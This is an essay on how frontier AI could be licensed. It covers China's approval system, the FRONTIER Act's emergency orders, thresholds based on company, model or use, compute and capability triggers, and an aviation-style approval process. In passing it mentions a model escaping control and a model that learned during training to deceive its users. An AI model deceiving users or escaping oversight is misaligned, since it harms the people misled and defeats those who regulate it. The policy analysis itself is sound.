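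China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials also test the service, and the company waits for approval before opening it to the public. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, when officials granted the first approvals.

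China has published some of its criteria. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The last rule prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything.

But these tests are mainly about content. The standard's list of risks begins with undermining state power and the socialist system, and also includes discrimination and violations of privacy. A service could pass every test and still be dangerously good at hacking. China's experience shows that a government can run an approval system for chatbots on a large scale, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a system can prevent the disasters that American proposals target.

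The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. These totals show that applicants can get approval, but not how many failed, gave up or changed their models to pass, so it is impossible to work out how strict the system is. As with American reactors, most of the system's effect may come from changes that applicants make before a formal refusal.

The measures haven't stopped Chinese companies from producing many of the world's best open-weight models. This is only weak evidence against the claim that any approval requirement will cripple an AI industry, because the measures cover only services for the public in China. They exempt research and internal use, and a company can reach foreign users without going through the same process.

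### Bills before Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees, with no further action by early September. In June, its lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill.

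Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on the risks of each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- Large developers would also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed it.
- The very largest would also retain an independent verification organization, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

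The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require licenses for verifiers but not for developers. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. As in Gujarat, that threat would work only if someone rechecked the verifiers' findings.

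A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines such a risk broadly as a present or impending danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, an attack or crime committed without real human oversight, or a model escaping control.

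The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the Secretary could stop a model for 135 days before needing a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

Had the bill been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, explain its reasons and state what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Unless the danger was too urgent, Anthropic would first have had a chance to fix the problem. It could have asked for a fast hearing, at which the government would have had to justify the order, and then gone to court. The bill would also make this process the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, though an official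 might still try to use export controls by citing some other danger.

The main difference between the FRONTIER Act and a license is that the bill would put the burden of proof on the government. A license applicant must show that a model is safe enough, whereas under the bill a release would go ahead unless the government could show that it was dangerous. When neither side has good evidence, as is common with rare disasters, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The bill would therefore allow many releases that a license would delay, including some that later turned out badly. It would also protect developers from officials who wanted to block a release only because they were nervous or disliked the developer.

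The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic risk in the areas it covers. According to the summary, its targets are SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. If federal enforcement were weak, states could no longer make up for it with stricter rules, although their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed a license in 2023, introduced a stricter bill in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. This requirement would amount to a license only if a bad result could keep a model off the market.

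Any real licensing law might also have to satisfy the First Amendment. If courts treated a model's software or output as protected speech, the government would probably need clear standards and quick decisions, and would have to justify each refusal before a judge. Those requirements would rule out a secret standard and make a license more like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

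Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the House bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He opposes a general pause, but he wants frontier developers to carry out mandatory risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators who work inside the company. He would also let the government block a risky training run. Under his proposal, a company that developed a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

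The waiting period is unusual because it covers internal use, which the June order largely misses and release rules can't cover. It would also be easier to check than a safety standard, at least for an evaluator who could see what the company was running. But the sixty days would be mostly wasted unless testers had a test that could reveal dangerous behavior in that time.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is fair, because Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily afford outside testers and resident evaluators. But a compulsory wait, like other regulatory delays, would probably help the leaders' rivals more than the leaders. The charge would be more convincing against the testing requirements than against the wait if those requirements also applied to challengers far behind the leaders.

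## Should an AI license attach to the company, the model or the use?

A license could attach to the company that develops AI, to a model, or to a particular use, as other AI rules have. California's safety law puts most of its duties on large developers, the Commerce Department's controls of June 2026 applied to two named models, and New York City's rules on hiring software apply to employers who use it.

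An entity-based rule applies to a company because of characteristics such as its size or research spending, while an activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a specified thing. Rules on models and rules on uses are both activity-based, because they apply to anyone who trains or releases a certain kind of model or uses AI for a certain purpose. Financial regulators have worked with this distinction for much longer than AI regulators, and the 2008 financial crisis showed the harm that gaps in the rules can cause.

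### Firms and activities in finance

Regulators supervise a bank as a whole firm. They make it hold a minimum level of capital, roughly the owners' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The minimum depends on everything the bank has lent or invested. Standards for handling payments can instead apply to anyone who moves customers' money, whatever else they do.

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) wrote *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* while at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They prefer an activity-based rule when a breakdown in the activity would itself cause the harm and regulators can prevent that breakdown without looking at the rest of the company. They prefer an entity-based rule when the danger is that a company combining several activities will fail.

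Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in cash. In a bad week, its derivatives contracts could require it to hand over $7 billion, and customers of its securities-lending business could ask for another $7 billion back. A regulator who checks each business separately will find enough cash, but if both demands come in the same week, the company will be $4 billion short.

*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) blames the near failure of the insurer AIG in 2008 on an interaction between these two businesses. The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers combined several kinds of short-term borrowing with mortgage investments they couldn't sell quickly. A regulator who looked at one activity at a time could have missed the danger at all three companies.

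Entity-based rules have gaps too. A diagram from the IMF (2014) shows how a risky activity can move from firms that a rule covers to firms that it doesn't, just as covered firms can escape an activity-based rule by switching activities. Kress and colleagues defend entity-based rules but accept that activity-based rules are better at catching a risk that many firms share, such as when they all hold the same investments.

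The United States has gone back and forth between regulating financial companies and regulating their activities. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators. The council can place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by designating it a threat to the financial system. It cannot regulate an activity itself and can only recommend that other agencies do so.

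The council designated AIG, Prudential and General Electric's finance arm in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued and won, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company, according to Dechert's *FSOC Relaxes Process to Designate Nonbanks as Systemically Important*. By 2018 the council had released all four.

In December 2019 the council announced that it would deal with risky activities first and designate a company only if that failed. It reasoned that singling out companies could distort competition and that existing regulators knew their industries better. In November 2023 it dropped this order of priority so it could respond to a threat whatever its source. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would restore most of the 2019 approach. The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT*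 (2026).

The council designated only four companies, and no designation lasted more than about five years. The activities approach depended on agencies that were free to ignore the council. After the council proposed stricter rules for money market funds in 2012, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted weaker ones. Five years is far too short to show whether designation prevents financial crises, so these episodes are mainly evidence about which approach is workable. The MetLife case suggests that officials should not pick AI companies one at a time. A law that covered every developer above a published level of spending would leave much less to argue about in court.

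Technology companies that have moved into finance are a closer parallel to AI developers. *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Evans and colleagues, 2022) points out that these companies offer payments through licensed subsidiaries. The licenses bind only the subsidiaries, but many of the risks come from data and computing systems that the whole group shares. Banks rent computing from some of the same groups, so one failure could disrupt both the banks and the payment services. The paper suggests either separating the financial business from the rest of the group or regulating the group as a whole. An AI license that covered only released models would have much the same weakness, because it would leave out the research operation that produced them.

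### The case for licensing the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper takes no position on whether these developers should need a license. It says its approach is compatible with duties ranging from disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants.

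Their main argument is that some serious risks don't come from the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method that a developer failed to protect, and use it to build powerful models of its own. An unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one model is a very capable agent but has no secret data about biological weapons, and another is much weaker but has some. A regulator who tested them separately might pass both, just as a regulator who checked the insurer's two businesses separately would have found enough cash.

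Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a company is easier to define than a model, since a law on models has to define which changes create a new one. A law that covers the company can instead require reports at regular intervals and whenever the company makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm.

Companies might try to stay below the spending limit by dividing their research among subsidiaries. This looks manageable, since banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and very few developers are large enough to need to do this.

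A bigger problem is that smaller firms might build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that covering large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading developers would still create risks that others don't, so a government would need rules for them anyway. That is a good reason to license companies, but not to rely on company licenses alone.

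### The case for licensing the model

A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer spends $10 million or $10 billion a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that test results may be an appropriate way to decide which developers to cover when the aim is to discourage misuse of particular dangerous abilities. Supporters add that model-based rules put the work of compliance on developers and leave businesses free to use AI as they see fit.

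Ball and Ramakrishnan object that what an AI system can do depends not just on the model, but also on the software around it and how much computing power the system uses while it runs. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, none of which would need a license by itself. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one meant having to apply for a license.

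Supporters can reply that a regulator could test the whole system as the developer plans to run it. The regulator could also require tests of any model that could plausibly be dangerous, so that developers couldn't avoid the license by not checking for danger. These tests would help, but they would work badly for a system that the developer changes every week.

Licensing the company avoids arguments about where one model ends and another begins, but people would still disagree about how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme requires somebody to judge which decisions bring a large gain in capability, and the two acknowledge that capabilities and risks would still be hard to measure.

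### The case for regulating the use

The same model can write a party invitation or recommend a dose of morphine. Supporters of use-based rules would regulate only the dosing advice. They say this lets developers experiment without waiting for permission. It can also make compliance the duty of the organization that knows the circumstances of the use. Many harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, are already illegal.

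But some dangers are present before anyone uses the model. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users generally could not detect this and might be deceived themselves. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police could pursue every case without any consequences for the developer whose model made the frauds possible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) similarly warns that enforcing rules against the makers of individual applications may miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over the technology.

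Use-based rules can also burden far more people. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or medical care. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill's wording might have required an employer to prepare both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

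Texas's wording isn't a good argument against use-based rules in general, because a better-drafted bill could cover only final decisions with serious consequences. The objection that dangers can arise in training is much harder to answer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines British policy, treats rules for frontier systems as an addition to rules on uses, and this seems right.

### One example under all three licenses

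Suppose a large AI company spends $5 billion a year on research and uses an unreleased model to write and test code for the next one. A small firm spends $20 million a year and trains its own model on the answers of the large company's released model, a technique known as distillation. The resulting model has comparable dangerous abilities. A hospital uses a two-year-old model to draft instructions for patients' medicines.

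In the table, a company license would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year, a model license would cover models with certain dangerous abilities, and a use license would cover the use of AI in fields such as medicine and lending.

| Case | Company license | Model license | Use license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's internal research | Covers it | Covers it only if the company needs permission before internal use | Misses it |
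| Small firm's distilled model | Misses it | Covers it | Misses it until someone uses the model in a licensed field |
| Hospital's older model | Misses the hospital | Probably misses it | Covers it |

Licensing the company works best for large companies. Inspectors could ask who has access to an unreleased model, what the model may change without approval and whether anyone checks the code it writes. A license that applied only at release would miss this internal use. Lawmakers could instead regulate AI research as a use of AI. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind for frontier developers only, under which they would wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

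The small firm would have to spend 50 times as much before it needed a company license. The government could require the large company, as a license condition, to watch for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk. That might prevent some copying, but it wouldn't affect a copy that already existed. A model license would cover the small firm if the requirement depended on what the model can do, but might not if it depended on training compute, since distillation can take much less compute than the original training.

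The hospital's model may have none of the dangerous abilities that a frontier license is meant to address, yet a wrong dose could still kill a patient. Licensing the developer or the model wouldn't show whether a pharmacist checks the instructions. Medical regulators are better placed to require that check, and they already review some devices that use AI. The risk to patients is therefore a good reason to regulate medical AI, but not to require a frontier license for every model a hospital might use.

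### Licensing the company and requiring notice of each model

Borio and colleagues recommend combining entity-based and activity-based rules where each can make up for the other's weaknesses. For AI, a government could license large developers and require them to give notice before releasing a major new model or starting to use it internally.

Evidence from other industries gives some support to the company half of this combination. Inspections reduced injuries at workplaces that needed no safety license, and most of the improvement at American reactors came after they were licensed. Both findings suggest that an organization's daily practices matter a great deal, and a company license would let inspectors examine them. But most of this evidence comes from single workplaces and plants, and it may not apply fully to a company with thousands of employees and many projects.

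If the notice came with a power to object, the regulator could hold back one unreleased model, which is a more believable threat than withdrawing a large company's whole license. Without that power, the notice would only be a form of registration, although inspectors could still use it to decide where to look.

A notice would also take the regulator less work than approving every model in advance. Suppose ten licensed companies each produce four major models and 100 smaller updates a year. Approving everything would require 1,040 decisions. With notices for major models alone, the regulator would receive 40 and could spend most of its time on the few models that looked dangerous. But if a company could go ahead whenever the regulator failed to object within 30 days, the regulator would face the same pressure as drug reviewers, whose approvals just before a deadline more often led to safety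 problems. It should at least be able to extend the period when a company's evidence is poor.

Aviation already requires approval of both a product and its maker. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies a company to build aircraft to that design. The 737 MAX crashes suggest that requiring both approvals adds little protection if the regulator depends on the same company for the evidence behind each.

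The combination would still miss the small firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that could cover it, in which company-wide rules apply to a developer once it has trained a single model above some threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a related proposal to let only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems. A law could therefore require a company to hold a license if it spends more than $1 billion a year or has a model with specified dangerous abilities.

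This would fill the most serious gap in a company license. To avoid overburdening a small new competitor, the government could require it only to secure and test the dangerous model, while large developers would also have to meet rules on their research, staff and internal oversight. In finance, Borio and colleagues likewise favor stricter rules for companies whose failure would do more damage.

Even then, the regulator would have to find out that the small firm had built such a model. A company's spending appears in its accounts, but a model's abilities may not be apparent until someone tests for them, and the firm would have good reason to delay testing.

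## What should trigger the need for an AI license?

A company has to know when it must apply for a license, preferably before it has built anything dangerous. Lawmakers could tie the requirement to the amount of computing used to train a model, to the company's revenue or research spending, or to dangerous abilities found in tests. They could also let a regulator designate particular companies or models. The table gives a rough judgment of each trigger.

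| Trigger | Known before training? | Easy to avoid? | Tracks danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly easy near the limit | Roughly, and less well than it used to |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Hard for an established company | Revenue poorly, research spending somewhat better |
| Capability threshold | No | Possible, by testing late or badly | Best, if the tests are valid |
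| Regulator's designation | Only if the regulator acts early | Hard | As well as the regulator's information allows |

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models it is about

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

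6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just under the limit of 10^26 in California's law.

A developer can do this sum before training starts, because it has to choose both numbers and reserve the chips in advance. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals say that companies should know before they finish a model that they will cross the EU's limit, because training takes so much planning.

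Outsiders can check how much computation went into training a model from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip can do at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 20,000 of these chips would need at least 26 weeks to reach 10^26 operations. A company that rents out the chips could make this check without seeing the model.

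Without such records, a limit is hard to enforce. The research group Epoch AI uses test scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is far too imprecise to distinguish 9.6 × 10^25 operations from 10^26.

The law also has to specify which operations count toward the limit. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The difference matters more now that developers use much more computing in later stages of training. In the example above, another 5% would push the model over the limit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European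 Commission that Heim co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

### The cut-offs in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York will use the same two thresholds from January 2027. New York's original law instead covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

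The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that the model is an exception.

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, the EU's threshold, and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. The 33 came from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list stops around mid-2025, so the EU's threshold must cover more models by now, although some listed models may never have been on sale in Europe.

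Far fewer models exceed 10^26 operations. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known models above that level. The first that Epoch AI identified was Grok-3, which xAI released that February. After California passed its law in September, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* put the number of models covered by the law at three.

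The best guide for late 2026 is a projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It puts the number of notable models above 10^26 at about 30 by the start of 2027, ranging from 10 in its cautious scenario to 80 in its aggressive one, and at more than 200 by 2030. If developers average as many models each as those on the 10^25 list did, 30 models would mean about 11 companies. Some of those may earn less than $500 million a year, so California's heavier duties probably apply to no more than about ten companies.

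### How fast does a compute limit go out of date?

Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount they need falls to a third each year, then two years later a developer could match the model in the example with

9.6 × 10^25 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is far below California's limit and barely above the EU's.

The figure of three comes from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Later estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several that are close to three. One is based on the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. It gives 3.2, with a 90% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.8.

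But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published it, campaigns for much tighter control of AI. The paper measured how fast the minimum compute used to reach each level of ability fell. Unlike the older study, it included gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful product.

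Anson Ho, who led the older study, now thinks the rate is higher too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Ho also warns that methods like MIRI's often rely on a handful of models, and that developers may train models to do well on the tests. The assumed factor of three now looks cautious. At Ho's best guess, the ability in the example would need less than 10^24 operations after two years.

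Efficiency improvements are a reason to lower the limit, but the leading developers also keep using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the limit is 10^26 and the largest models are right at it. In two years, the government would have to raise the limit to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep it at the frontier, or lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep it at the same level of ability, even at the slower rate of progress. The two figures differ by a factor of 225, so a legislature has to decide whether the limit should follow the frontier or stay at a fixed level of ability.

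Lowering the limit soon becomes unmanageable. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^23 within three years to keep covering equally capable models. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that compute limits would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

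Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable but, as with any rising threshold, models with dangerous abilities would eventually become exempt. Companies also don't know how much compute their rivals use, so the regulator would have to publish an updated threshold regularly.

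The European Commission has a legal duty to update its limit when necessary. California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions. The European arrangement seems better because the right limit may change tenfold in a year.

### Is compute still a useful filter?

Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available first filter, though they did not claim that it measures danger. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a company that cuts its compute substantially will usually get a worse model. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute limit mostly spares small developers. In their scheme, a company that crossed the limit would have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed.

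The computer scientist Sara Hooker was much more critical in 2024, calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her, lists several ways to get around a compute limit. A developer can make a model more capable by giving it more time to work on each answer, which uses no training compute. It can also distill a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original.

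Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were an early test of this criticism. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball argued that many limits would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. That seems right for a limit of 10^26 but only partly right for the EU's limit of 10^25. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably exceeded 10^25, because it seems OpenAI built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Their smaller versions probably fell below it. DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to catch up with o1 within months on less training compute, isn't on the list either.

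Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. A regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5, which was older and less capable. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary.

Compute still helps predict what a model can do, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 versions of models released since 2022. It used earlier models to estimate the highest scores that developers could expect from a given amount of compute, then checked the estimates on later ones. The estimates held up well on four of six tests, but the attainable scores on math kept rising. Hacking may turn out to be more like math, since in both fields a computer can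 often check whether an answer works, which makes post-training easier.

The case for using compute as a filter still holds, but it is weaker. Erben and colleagues themselves say that compute is now less correlated with ability. A compute limit can still identify the companies training at the largest scale, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are.

### Revenue and research spending

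A company's accounts show its revenue and spending before it starts a training run. Companies would also find it hard to avoid a threshold based on either, because New York and California count the revenue of affiliated companies together.

But revenue is a strange measure of danger. A startup with $3 billion from investors could train a frontier model without any revenue, and California's law would subject it only to the lighter duties. A threshold based on research spending, such as the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover it.

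New York's original limit was on the cost of computing, which would have gone out of date even faster than a limit on operations. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls to a third each year, the cost of that ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Matching a model that cost $100 million to train would then cost about $5 million two years later.

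### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, at which stricter duties begin. Several leading developers already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. At the "critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development.

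Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold usually requires judgment rather than a single score. Companies ask the model expert questions about laboratory work, set it hacking challenges and sometimes compare how well novices do a task with and without its help. Their own staff then judge the results. The director of the National Security Agency makes a similar judgment under the American review order.

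If the tests are valid, then of the four triggers, this one is the closest to the actual danger. It is still an indirect measure, because harm also depends on who gets the model and how well others can defend themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers limits on the risk itself, which would be better in principle but require estimates that are much harder to make.

The main drawback of a capability threshold is that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the threshold can trigger a license for releasing a model or using it internally, but not for starting to train it. Testing partly trained versions helps if developers do it often enough. A government could also require a company to get permission before training a more powerful successor to a model that came close to the threshold.

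A developer can delay its tests or run them without the tools and extra training that would bring out a model's full ability. The law would have to specify when and how to test, and let someone else repeat the tests.

### Staying just below the line

The developer in the example could have trained on about 41.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26 operations. By stopping at 40 trillion, it avoids the law and gives up 4% of that data, which would hardly affect the model. Heim and Koessler are right that large cuts in compute make a model less capable, but a company near the limit needs only a small cut to stay under it.

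Businesses in other fields also cluster just below regulatory thresholds. Many French labor rules begin when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a cluster of firms just below that size and a sharp drop above it, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. But Askenazy, Breda and colleagues reported in 2022 that much of the cluster came from firms understating their staff numbers, and that it was far less visible in payroll records.

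After 2010, American banks faced extra regulation once their assets passed $10 billion, and more once they passed $50 billion. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below these thresholds slowed their growth. Congress raised the $50 billion threshold substantially in 2018.

It is too early to say whether AI developers do the same, and Epoch AI's estimates are too imprecise to show a cluster at 9.9 × 10^25. The French case suggests that developers might report false figures as well as train smaller models, so a regulator should get records from the companies that supply the chips. Increasing the duties gradually would also weaken the incentive to stay below the threshold. A company has much less reason to stop short of 10^26 if crossing it means sending in one more form than if it means a six-month review.

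### A cheap filter first, tests second

No trigger does well on every point, so Heim and Koessler propose using two in sequence. Companies that train models above a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test those models, and the test results would determine which models need strict controls. A license could work the same way. A company would give notice before a large training run, and would need permission to release or use the model only if the tests found dangerous abilities.

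The threshold for selecting models should be low, and crossing it should require little of developers. Suppose developers train 200 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A high threshold selects 15 models, including 6 of the dangerous ones, while a lower threshold selects 50, including 9. If testing costs $1 million per selected model, the lower threshold costs an extra $35 million a year and finds three additional dangerous models, which would probably be worth it. If every selected model needed a full license application at $20 million, the extra cost would be $700 million, and companies would have much more reason to stay below the threshold.

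Some protections have to apply before a model is tested. A thief can steal a model before anyone has measured what it can do, so the duty to secure it has to start when training starts and depend on compute or spending. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions, provided the government can lift them if the model turns out to be harmless.

The filter would still miss some models, such as the small firm's distilled model in the earlier example, which a spending limit would also miss. The regulator would have to designate that model itself, as the Commission can under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act when it learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the EU's enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

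Designation is hard to game because a company can't be sure of escaping it by staying under a numerical threshold. But without a fixed threshold, companies also can't plan for it with confidence, and officials could use it against a developer they dislike. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems. Designation can also come too late, for example if a small firm has already published its model's parameters.

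## What should a license holder have to show, and who should judge it?

A trigger decides who has to apply for a license, but the law must also say what evidence applicants must provide and who judges it. *Certified Safe* gives the most detailed answer so far, adapting the process the Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve a new type of aircraft. It describes a new federal agency that would follow each large model from the first plans through its release and use, and could halt the work at several points.

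Aviation's safety record is a large part of the appeal. By the paper's count, accidents in American commercial aviation had killed only two people since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, although the same agency had approved the aircraft.

### Approval in five stages

A company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would first report the planned total. The agency could also apply this process to a model slightly below that limit, or to a smaller one with an unusual design. The company would not have to submit safety evidence yet, but it would start discussing with the agency how it might show that new features are safe.

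The company applies for permission before training starts. It describes the model, training data, intended use and schedule. It also predicts how the model will score on tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. Its security and other precautions have to suit a model somewhat more capable than the one it predicts. A board of agency officials and independent experts can refuse permission if it can't verify the reasoning behind the predictions, or if the precautions aren't in place.

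The agency can judge the predictions before there is a model to test. A company that overestimates its model's abilities pays for precautions it doesn't need, and it risks an interruption if it underestimates them. But this approach depends on accurate predictions, and past predictions have been less accurate for some abilities, such as math, than for others.

During training, the company compares partly trained versions of the model with its predictions. If the model improves faster than expected, the company must revise the predictions and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases the board can stop the run, for example if the model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training and is still improving quickly. The board can also stop a run that it would not have approved had it seen the revised predictions at the start.

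Meanwhile, the agency writes a list of requirements for the finished model, and the company plans how to show that the model meets each one. Aircraft requirements are very specific. For instance, emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. New designs must meet extra requirements, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32.

The fourth stage is the decision on release. The company runs its tests, and the agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. If the agency can't confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence or find that the model fails. The company may then alter the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release that the requirement doesn't cover.

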